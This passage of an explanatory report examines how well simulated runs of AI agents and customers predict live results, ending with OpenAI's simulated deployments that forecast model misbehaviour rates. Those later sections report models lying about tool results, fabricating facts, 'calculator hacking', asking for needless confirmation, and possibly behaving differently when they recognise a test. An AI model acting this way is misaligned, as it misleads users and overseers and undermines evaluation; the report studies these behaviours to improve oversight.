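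The other control replaces one simulated part at a time with the real one. In the invoice example, the simulated worker can be a script that plants errors in 20% of correctly copied invoices, and the simulated reviewer can be a script that misses 30% of errors at random. The four combinations of real and simulated parts might give these invented results.

| Worker | Reviewer | Items wrong at the end |
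|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 6.0% |
| Live | Simulated | 7.8% |
| Simulated | Live | 6.0% |
| Live | Live | 11.0% |

The live worker adds 1.8 points because it makes mistakes on 26% of invoices, and the live reviewer alone adds nothing. The remaining 3.2 points appear only when both are live, because the reviewer is worse at spotting the live worker's mistakes than planted ones. A company that replaced the worker first and then the reviewer would not have tested the live reviewer alone (the third row), and would have blamed the reviewer for all 3.2 points.

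Williams and colleagues gave the LLM that imitated software tools in their coding sessions real material, including the code files, the tool outputs from the original session and read-only access to network services. Each addition on its own made the sessions more realistic. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time with none of the additions and 49.5% of the time with all of them. The team had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so a new judge might still find differences that this one missed.

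A substitution can also be too narrow to support the conclusion drawn from it. The *Practical Recipe* study tests whether simulated results differ from real ones because the simulated objects differ slightly from the real objects. In one task, it replaces a simulated banana with five other objects, including a carrot and a hotdog. The success rates changed but the ranking of the models did not, and the study concludes that the simulator's overall realism matters more than the choice of object. This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task in one simulator.

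### Does the error change the decision?

A simulator can mispredict the score of every design and still identify the best one. It picks the wrong design only if its errors differ between designs by more than the predicted gap. The company's simulation put the reviewer 4 points ahead of the expensive worker, but its errors for the two differed by 6 points, so their order was reversed in live runs.

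Such uneven errors occur in practice. *AutoEval* (2025) found that results from the SIMPLER simulator matched real robots well for opening a drawer. But for putting an eggplant in a sink, one control program did very badly in simulation but often succeeded in reality.

*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can judge when a simulator's fault matters. The simulator predicts how quickly a system that runs LLMs will answer requests. Hwang and colleagues introduced one of seven faults at a time. One fault gives each data transfer between graphics processors its own connection, although the transfers share one in the specified system. This leaves out congestion, so every design that transfers data looks faster than it is. Whether the fault changes which design looks best depends on the workload, because longer documents mean larger transfers.

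The researchers built 29 pairs of problems. The two problems in a pair have different workloads, but in both the simulator has the same fault, makes wrong predictions and recommends the same design. An intact version of the simulator supports that recommendation for only one of the two workloads. Someone who always follows the faulty simulator therefore gets exactly half the problems right. So does someone who can spot the fault but can't tell when it matters and always keeps the recommendation.

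Thirteen LLMs, each able to read the simulator's code and results, attempted each pair of problems three times. GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65. Every other model solved both in fewer than half. About a quarter of the answers that correctly identified the fault still chose the wrong design. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to check the code against the specification first made it more likely to reject recommendations, good or bad. It correctly overturned bad recommendations 59 times instead of 34, but kept good ones only 60 times instead of 76. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction implies something is wrong, so part of the change may be a response to that implication.

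This is a reason for researchers validating a simulation to do more than list its faults. If a fault can be repaired, they should repair it, rerun all the designs and see whether the recommendation changes. If it can't, they can work out how much more it would have to affect some designs than others to reverse their ranking, then choose live runs that could reveal a difference of that size.

*SIRIS* can't show how often simulation errors lead to bad decisions, because the researchers made the fault matter in exactly half the problems. They also judged correctness against another simulator, though they did compare four scheduling policies on real hardware. Both the faulty and the intact simulator recommended the policy that produced the first piece of an answer fastest, and the runs were inconclusive about which policy handled the most text per second. So the study contains no case on real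 hardware in which overruling the simulator led to a better system.

### Guarantees over many scenarios

A simulation may match live behaviour in the conditions tested but not in others. In *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, Iyengar, Lin and Wang (2025) ask how large the gap between simulated and live behaviour is likely to be in a new scenario, given the gaps in many earlier ones. For the invoice company, a scenario could be a client with its own kind of invoice.

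The method computes a confidence interval for each client's live error rate and takes the value in it that is farthest from the simulated rate. If 11 of a client's 100 live invoices were wrong and the simulation gave 6%, the observed gap is 5 points. But the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 19%, so the worst-case gap is about 13 points. The worst-case gap that 90% of the company's clients don't exceed is an estimate of the largest error to expect for nine new clients out of ten. Repeating this for every percentage gives a fidelity quantile curve. If the curve stays low and flat but rises steeply at the end, the simulator is usually accurate but occasionally far off, and an average wouldn't show this.

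Some of the intervals will miss the true live rate, so the company has to read the curve slightly further along. If the intervals have an average confidence level γ and the company wants a limit that holds for a share τ of new clients, it reads the curve at

γτ + (1 − γ)

With 95% intervals and a target of 90%, that is 90.5%. With 50% intervals it would be 95%.

Iyengar and colleagues tried this on 235 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with four LLMs simulating the people who answered. All four came closer to the real answers than random guessing on more than 80% of the questions, but had large errors on some of the rest. The survey has so many participants that the researchers could compare their curve with one based on everybody's answers. The estimated curve was far too pessimistic with 50 people per question, but much closer with about 500 or more.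 An agent evaluation that needed 500 live runs in each of many scenarios would be expensive.

The formula above also assumes a very large number of scenarios. Iyengar and colleagues prove a version for limited numbers, but it is very cautious. With 235 scenarios, 95% confidence and their own intervals, someone aiming to cover 90% of new scenarios has to use the largest worst-case gap, and even then the theorem guarantees coverage of only about 79%. Iyengar and colleagues call tightening these limits an immediate priority.

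Every version requires the new scenario to come from the same population as the old ones. If all the company's past clients were small shops, the curve's guarantee would not cover a hospital. An updated worker can change the live error rate for every client, so the company would have to measure the curve again.

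## What have comparisons of simulated and live results found?

Few studies have compared a simulation with its live counterpart, and their results are mixed. A simulation came close to live results when researchers had measured its probabilities on the same model in the same situations. In other cases, even when the average looked about right, the simulation often made large errors about which tasks succeed, how much individuals differ and why things go wrong.

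### A simulated agent based on five live runs

In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) tested a method for making agents plan more reliably, using a simulated agent for most of the tests. The agent works through a job made up of linked steps. On each turn, it sees the status of every step (such as "pending" or "completed"), chooses an action and predicts which statuses will change. The method, called Hybrid-WM, adds a small neural network, trained on the same kind of job, that makes its own prediction. If the two predictions differ too much, the agent has to reconsider.

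Song and Cai compared eleven methods on 400 test tasks, running each task eight times per method, for about 35,000 runs in total. To save money, they replaced the LLM, GPT-4o-mini, with a program that draws the agent's actions, wrong predictions, formatting errors and token use at random. The tasks still followed their real rules. The program's parameters came from five live runs in one of the four environments, TaskGraph. Song and Cai applied them to the other three with a scaling factor of 0.90, which they don't explain. Five runs are very weak evidence of how often an agent completes its task, but somewhat better evidence of its error rate per step, since each run has several steps.

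Song and Cai then ran GPT-4o-mini live in all four environments. The table compares these runs with the simulation. "Agent alone" means an agent that replans as it goes without help from the neural network.

| | Simulated | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, agent alone | 66.8% | 100% |
| Tasks completed, Hybrid-WM | 83.8% | 100% |
| Statuses predicted wrongly, agent alone | 20.5% | 17.6% |
| Statuses predicted wrongly, Hybrid-WM | 7.9% | 3.5% |
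| Tokens per completed task, agent alone | 16,389 | 2,371 |
| Tokens per completed task, Hybrid-WM | 15,021 | 2,850 |

In the simulation, Hybrid-WM raised the task completion rate by 17 percentage points. The live runs could not show this gain because the agent completed every task without Hybrid-WM. The simulated agent was clearly far too likely to fail on these tasks, though Hybrid-WM may still help on harder ones. Wrong predictions fell by similar amounts in the live runs (14.1 points) and the simulation (12.6 points). This fall is the simulation's best-supported result, although Song and Cai had set the parameters partly to match the live rate of wrong predictions.

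The live agent mispredicted more than one status in six and still finished every task. It sees the true statuses again before its next choice, so a wrong prediction does not necessarily do lasting harm. For the same reason, the chance of at least one error is a poor guide to how many runs fail. Song and Cai calculate that chance as 97.8% for the simulated agent alone over ten steps, assuming independent errors.

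Song and Cai report that the simulator also overestimated token use, by a factor of three to four on the five calibration runs. In the simulation, Hybrid-WM used 8% fewer tokens per completed task than the agent alone, because it wasted fewer on failed attempts. In the live runs, the agent alone had no failed attempts, and Hybrid-WM used 20% more tokens. A company using the simulated figures to choose the cheaper option would therefore choose Hybrid-WM, which was more expensive in the live runs.

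The simulator also underestimated success on the calibration runs. The paper reports the gap as "0.10–0.18%", which is probably a mistake for 10 to 18 percentage points, because the main results table also prints proportions such as 0.838 under a percent sign. If so, the simulation didn't match even the runs that supplied its parameters.

The scaling factor looks doubtful too. Without help, the live agent mispredicted 14.2% of statuses in TaskGraph and between 17.0% and 20.0% in the other three environments. Song and Cai don't specify which parameters they multiplied by 0.90. If they included the rate of wrong predictions, they lowered a rate that should have gone up by about a fifth or more.

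Song and Cai warn that their simulated results are controlled comparisons under the calibrated assumptions, not guaranteed estimates of live performance. This fairly describes what the simulation can support. But in the abstract they claim that the method "consistently improves task success" without mentioning that most of the evidence comes from a simulated agent.

### Two live results for the same model

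Another table in the paper compares four LLMs with and without Hybrid-WM. It labels GPT-4o-mini's TaskGraph results as live and lists success rates of 75.5% without the method and 79.5% with it. Elsewhere in the paper, the live TaskGraph success rates are 100% both with and without it. The rates of wrong predictions also differ, falling with Hybrid-WM from 17.1% to 1.4% in this table and from 14.2% to 4.0% in the other live results.

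One possible explanation is that the 75.5% and 79.5% are averages of live results from TaskGraph and simulated results from the other environments. Another is that the 100% excludes failed runs, since the overall figures cover only "completed episodes". If that means runs that reached their goal, the success rate had to be 100%. Leaving out failed runs would also explain why the agent alone has a lower rate of wrong predictions in the overall figures (14.2% instead of 17.1%), but not why Hybrid-WM has a higher one (4.0% instead of 1.4%), because failed runs should contain more errors. The 75.5% can't come from the five calibration runs, because five runs can only give multiples of 20%.

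Song and Cai don't reconcile the two sets of results. The live advantage in success is zero in one set and 4 points in the other, both much smaller than the simulated 17 points. Even with 200 runs of each kind, a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

The same table shows gains of 17 points for Claude 3 Haiku, 18 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 26 for Llama 3 8B. These are estimates from the calibrated simulation, so they aren't evidence that the method works on other models.

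A live test is more informative if the agent sometimes fails. Song and Cai ran such a test on different tasks, in which GPT-4o-mini had to navigate a large database of linked facts. Hybrid-WM raised success from 83.3% to 87.2% and lowered the rate of wrong predictions from 88.8% to 79.7%. Both changes were in the direction the simulation predicted for the original tasks. But wrong predictions fell by only a tenth, compared with four-fifths in the four original environments, so the size of the effect differed even between live tests.

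### A separate probability for every situation

A parametric simulation can do much better if it takes its probabilities directly from the model. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how group size affects the way LLM agents settle on a shared word, including in groups of around 10,000 agents, which are far too large to run live. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "her" and "his". Both gain 100 points if they pick the same word and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few encounters.

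An LLM calculates a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. For each possible memory, Flint and colleagues gave the model the corresponding prompt, recorded the probabilities of the two words and rescaled them to add up to 1. In the simulation, an agent looks up the probabilities for its current memory and uses them to draw a word at random.

This is possible because there are few memories. An encounter can go four ways, since each of the two agents picks one of two words. The number of different memories of up to *H* encounters, including the empty one, is therefore

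1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4^*H* = (4^(*H*+1) − 1) / 3

A memory of up to five encounters gives 1,365 possible prompts. If the agents could choose among ten words, each encounter would have 100 possible outcomes, and there would be ten billion possible memories of exactly five encounters. If agents exchange free text, nobody could list all the possible situations.

To check the stored probabilities, Flint and colleagues had Microsoft's Phi-4 write out its answer 1,000 times for each of the 64 possible memories of exactly three encounters. In four of the 64 cases, the model's choices differed significantly from the stored probability. About three would do so by chance. This is strong evidence that the stored probabilities match the model's live choices, because with 1,000 answers the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

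They also compared simulated and live results for whole groups, using three combinations of model and word pair, and report close agreement. This comparison is weaker because each live result comes from only 50 runs, or 20 for the largest model. A share near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points with 50 runs and 11 with 20, so the comparison could have missed moderate differences. There are no live results for the largest groups, where the simulation's predictions depend on the stored probabilities and the rules of the game being right.

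There is good reason to trust the probabilities in this case because they come from the same model and prompts that the live agents would use, so they don't have to transfer from another setting. An agent's memory is also the only part of its history that can influence its next choice, so a probability for each memory captures how earlier encounters affect later ones. A single rate per step cannot capture this.

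Flint and colleagues also show that a single rate can be misleading. Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but simulated groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A simulation based only on the agents' initial preference would have predicted the wrong word. The researchers compared their results with a simpler model of this kind, in which memory doesn't change the agents' preferences. Even for Phi-4, whose groups came closest to this model, its predictions were far off for five of the eleven word pairs.

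The method requires the model to give its answer first, and the researchers' prompt ensured that it did. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of each word depends on the reasoning, which differs from run to run. For the invoice company, the bigger obstacle is that every invoice is a new situation. It could measure a separate error rate for each type of invoice, but invoices of the same type would still differ.

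### The right average from the wrong individuals

A live model may still give unrealistic results when it stands in for people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* repeated an experiment on cooperation with LLM agents in place of about 1,200 human participants. In every round, each participant chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours in a network or defect. Two cooperating neighbours earned 7 units each. A defector earned 10 from a cooperating neighbour, who earned nothing, and two defectors also earned nothing. One network was a grid in which everyone had four neighbours, and in the other the number ranged from 2 to 16. In a control condition, the neighbours changed every round.

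The researchers tried nine open models on the grid and chose Llama 4 because its average was closest to that of the human participants. Its agreement on the grid therefore results from calibration, and the other network is a fairer test. The table gives the average share of rounds in which participants cooperated, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
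|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Llama 4 reproduced the general course of the experiment, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Its averages were within 4 to 9 points of the human averages, but its agents were much more alike than the people were, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbours.

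The averages also hide an error in the direction of an effect. When their neighbours kept changing, people cooperated about 8 points less on both networks. Llama 4 cooperated 5 points less on the grid but 5 points more on the uneven network, so a researcher relying on the simulation would have predicted the wrong direction there. Yet Llama 4's average was closest to the human average on the uneven network with changing neighbours.

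This happened because the agents followed different rules from people. People's probability of cooperating rose roughly linearly with the number of neighbours who had just cooperated. Llama 4's agents often responded more steeply. On the grid, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. For agents that had just cooperated, the simulated probabilities on the grid were typically off by about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random reduced this error to about 26 points.

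The study also tested a much cruder simulation, in which everyone cooperates independently with a probability equal to the human average. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, this simulation reproduced the spread of individual cooperation rates better than Llama 4 did (a Wasserstein distance of 0.074, compared with 0.091). It was also better on the grid with changing neighbours, but worse on the uneven network with changing neighbours. The comparison somewhat favours the crude simulation, because it starts from the correct average. Still, replacing random draws with a real LLM doesn't guarantee a result closer to human behaviour.

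### Simulated customers and real people

The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents that handle requests for a shop or an airline. A program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state and, where the task requires it, gave the customer the right information. An LLM normally plays the customer, but two studies had people play the same customers with the same instructions.

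Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four shopping tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The study used 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with people in the United States. These averages differ by about 5 points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. It averages the size of the gap at each difficulty level, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

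The human figures come from roughly 150 conversations at each level, and the simulated figures from only 15. Those 15 also determined which tasks belonged to the level, so part of the 15.1 points comes from the method.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* provides a baseline for judging such errors. Its 451 participants tried all 165 shop and airline tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and three separate groups of people covered every task. Comparing these groups with one another still gave a calibration error of 8.1 points. GPT-4o, the best simulated customer, had an error of 9.6 points, and nine of the 12 general-purpose models in the main results had errors between 10 and 13. By this measure, the simulated customers differed from people only slightly more than the groups of people differed from one another. Seshadri and colleagues report no such baseline, and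 their study used a different agent and different difficulty levels, so it is hard to say how much of the 15.1 points would remain after accounting for differences between groups of people.

The overall success rate differed more clearly. The GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, at up to 77.8%, and lower with four models specially trained to imitate people or users. The researchers attribute the lower rates to those four models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

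Simulated customers are easier to serve because they explain themselves well. GPT-4o, playing a customer, wrote three words or fewer in 1% of turns, compared with 29% for people, and was polite in 49% of turns, compared with 15%. In a task about returning an air purifier, the simulated customer explained the request in full sentences and finished in three turns. The person typed only a name and a postcode, had to try again after an authentication error, didn't know which order it was and took eight turns. An agent tested only on customers like the simulated one rarely has to ask for missing information.

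Real customers may be harder still, because the participants in both studies were playing a role and had nothing at stake. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* also used an LLM to check the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had followed the instructions well, whereas a company's customers include people who would have failed that check.

### Who caused the failures

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure. The two sets suggested different things to fix, which matters because simulations are often used to find out what needs fixing.

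| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The samples are small, but a difference this large in the agent's share of the failures would be unlikely by chance. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's own mistakes. With people, failures more often happened because the customer misunderstood something or did only part of what the task required. The developer could respond by making the agent check what customers want before it acts.

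The errors also depend on who the customers are, which an average over all users would hide. In the United States, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the White speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. Because race and dialect go together in this sample, their effects can't be separated. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria didn't differ significantly from those in the United States, but the calibration errors ranged from 15.6 to 18.9 points.

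Both studies tried to improve the simulated customers by changing their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues told them to be less polite, which improved agreement for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but worsened it for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. The change also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level.

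*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* used more detailed instructions on 50 tasks, telling the simulated customers to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. They were polite in 28% of turns, down from 44% and closer to the 11% for people. But their expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. They also predicted the agent's success less well, with calibration error rising from 18 to 29 points.

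A simulation could match the live success rate exactly and still not show what customers thought. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures to be successful, and a third of those it scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An LLM's ratings can't replace people's, because GPT-5.1, given the same questionnaire, rated the agent much more human-like than people did, by about half the length of the scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was done.

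### Choosing between agents

Developers mostly use τ-bench to compare agents. Neither study shows whether tests with simulated customers rank agents correctly, because people talked to only one agent in each study. When the simulated customers are never vague, an agent that handles vague requests well gains little from that skill, so it might not outscore a weaker agent.

Two equally good agents can also get different scores if different models play the customer. Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer for a GPT-4o agent. On all 115 shopping tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone comparing published scores for two agents therefore has to check that the same model played the customer for both.

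*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using simulated customers to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Nubank's team similarly tried 29 configurations of its payment-card agent on simulated customers and left the final decision to a live experiment. A simulation used for screening has to keep the good configurations, but its success rates don't need to be accurate.

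The live experiment is necessary even if the simulated customers are perfectly realistic, because the configuration that scores best in simulation may just be lucky. The roughly 16,000 simulated conversations come to about 550 for each of the 29 configurations if the team divided them equally. If every configuration had a true success rate of 70%, each measured rate would have a standard error of about 2 points, and the best of the 29 would look about 4 points better than average by chance. A live trial of that configuration would expose the false lead.

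A live trial of only the top-ranked configurations would not reveal good ones that did badly with simulated customers. A company can find out how often this happens by adding a few low-ranked configurations to the trial. If they do as well with real customers as the top-ranked ones, the simulation isn't screening configurations effectively.

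## How well did OpenAI's simulated deployments predict the real ones?

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI reused messages from real ChatGPT users instead of having a language model play the customer, as the τ-bench studies did. They had a new model answer the messages, and after its release they compared the results with hundreds of thousands of live conversations. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecast misbehaviour rates were within a factor of two of the live rates. Overall, though, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

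### Old conversations, new replies

The method has four steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a grader, GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions, check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
4. After the release, have the same grader check the replies that the new model gives to real users.

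The simulation runs the actual new model, so the model's rate of misbehaviour is a result of the simulation, whereas in a parametric simulation it is an input. The simulation replaces the model's real circumstances with a conversation that an older model took part in and an imitation of the software around ChatGPT. The invoice company could do something similar by running last month's invoices through a new worker before switching to it.

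The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and the researchers left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Eleven of the 20 behaviours are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcomes, since those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

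### How close the forecasts came

Across the 20 behaviours and three releases, forecast and live rates correlated at 0.91 on the log scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median multiplicative error of 1.5. The largest errors were roughly ten times worse. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

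| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The correlation of 0.91 overstates how well the simulation predicted live rates. Some behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others, and this pattern changes little from one model to the next, so any forecast that reproduces it will correlate strongly with the live rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's live rates. Both methods have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

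### Compared with selected prompts

OpenAI's usual safety tests include Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but they don't represent ordinary use. Williams and colleagues compared them with simulated deployments on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. When a live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

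Three of the selected prompts' six misses concern extremist content. None of the models gave a disallowed reply to those prompts, so the test predicted no change in all three cases. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the selected prompts in 7 of 10. Never producing a failure is a serious weakness in a test, but the headline figures count this weakness three times. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 20 and the selected prompts for 16.

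In the first preregistered test described here, the researchers checked whether the simulation also predicted GPT-5.4's actual rates better than Challenging Prompts did. Challenging Prompts doesn't produce an estimate of the live rate, so for each behaviour they fitted a line relating its test results to live rates for three earlier models. A line fitted to only three points is a weak baseline. For illegal but non-violent activity, it predicted a rate of 0.7 in 100,000, and the live rate was 11.4 in 100,000.

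The simulation's forecasts were closer than the other method's for six of the nine behaviours, and a test of the average difference between the methods gave p = 0.047. The researchers first calculated how much better or worse the simulation scored on each behaviour. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either method. Nine differences have 512 possible combinations of signs, and 24 of these give an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed average (24 / 512 = 0.047).

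The result also depends on the version of the analysis. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and registered the forecasts from the improved simulation on 20 April, after the release. It later corrected two errors in the baselines.

| Version | p, against selected prompts | p, against GPT-5.2's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.13 | 0.64 |
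| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, baselines corrected | 0.047 | 0.66 |

Both corrections made the simulation look worse, which is evidence of the researchers' honesty. But the researchers made them after seeing the outcomes, so they say the 0.047 should not be called confirmatory. Anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, and any advantage these had over the selected prompts could have been due to chance.

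### Compared with the previous model's rate

The other preregistered comparison matters more for anyone who borrows rates from another model. It tested whether the simulation was more accurate than assuming that each of GPT-5.4's rates would equal GPT-5.2's. Conditions for borrowing a rate could hardly be better, since the two models share a developer, a product and a grader, and are only a few months apart. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). This was largely due to three common behaviours. The simulation did much better on lying about tools but worse by about as much on fabricated facts, and its result on calculator hacking made the average worse overall.

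The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate for eight of the eleven behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that a company most needs to know about large changes. However, dividing the behaviours this way favours the simulation, because the error from repeating the old rate is the size of the change itself. The behaviours that changed most are therefore those for which the old rate was a poor forecast.

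Before a release, a company knows only which rates the simulation predicts will change. For eight behaviours, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the forecast was the better estimate of GPT-5.4's live rate for four of them. It correctly predicted large shifts in lying about tools and needless confirmation, but fabricated facts and calculator hacking increased when it had predicted large drops.

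Part of this error would cancel if OpenAI compared two simulations instead of a simulation with live data. If the simulation underestimates harassment for both models, the ratio between its two results can still be right, and OpenAI can multiply the old model's live rate by that ratio. In the harassment case, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which turns GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0 into a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4. That is closer to GPT-5.4's live rate of 63.4 than the plain forecast of 36.5. Over the nine kinds of content with published figures for both simulations, the typical error (the geometric mean) would have been a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the plain forecasts and 1.6 for GPT-5.2's rates. These differences are small, and the calculation uses outcomes that are already known. OpenAI has since started comparing simulations with each other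 to reduce this kind of error.

Of the 27 changes in the rate of disallowed content between successive versions, 25 were less than fourfold. The two exceptions were for extremist content, whose live rate never reached 5 in 100,000. As a rough guide, a parametric simulation that takes its rate from the previous version of the same model, in the same product, should therefore test at least the range from a quarter of that rate to four times it. A rate borrowed from another developer or task needs a much wider range, as the evidence on sycophancy shows.

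Error rates taken from an older model can't predict a behaviour that the older model didn't have, even with a wide range around them. One such behaviour is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit on simulated conversations and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release. This is only modest evidence that the audit would catch the next new behaviour, because they looked for calculator hacking retrospectively and it was fairly common.

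### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

The simulation predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the live rate was 35.2 per 100,000. A control in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies in its own past conversations helps to find the cause of this gap, because it adds a third rate to compare with these two.

| Comparison | What differs | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
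| GPT-5.4 simulated in GPT-5.2's conversations and in its own | The conversations | Change in how people use the model |
| GPT-5.4 simulated in its own conversations and live | The software around the model | Faults in the simulated environment |
| GPT-5.4 simulated in GPT-5.2's conversations and live | Both | The full error of the forecast |

Changing the conversations never shifted a rate by more than about 2.5 times, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold gap (21 / 2.5 ≈ 8). Even with the right model and conversations, the simulation made calculator hacking far too rare, and adding more conversations would not have helped.

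Williams and colleagues suspect the error arose mainly because they ran the model through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, a setup they have since changed. They don't show which difference suppressed the calculator hacking. The prediction was furthest off for a behaviour involving a tool, which is at least plausible because tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce.

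The conversations still matter for the more ordinary errors. The typical behaviour's rate varied more from week to week while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, which makes even a model's own live rate from two months earlier somewhat out of date. The researchers think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

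### Can the model tell that it isn't in real use?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. For the study's ordinary evaluations, which included coding tasks and exam questions, the figure was at least 98.9%. It usually recognised these by their format, such as a prompt asking for a file called `solution.py`.

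The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Such statements appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations in two groups of alignment tests. The simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one on this and every other measure, a clear advantage over invented scenarios. However, the experiment put GPT-5.2 into its own past conversations, so it doesn't show whether a new model would notice that the earlier replies in a conversation aren't in its style.

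### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session. If the simulation connected an unreleased model to the real tools, the model could cause the harm the simulation is supposed to predict, such as deleting files or leaking data. Another LLM therefore simulates the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 wrote new endings for these sessions.

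Giving the simulator real material, such as the record of the original session, raised the share of simulated endings that fooled a judge from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to what would be expected if the judge were guessing. The record helps only as long as the new model does roughly what the old one did, because an agent that takes a different route soon needs outputs that the record doesn't contain.

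The team also had GPT-5.4 rewrite the endings of its own sessions. The rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones, just about within the error bars. This is better evidence about rates than the judge's guesses, though it covers only a model in its own sessions.

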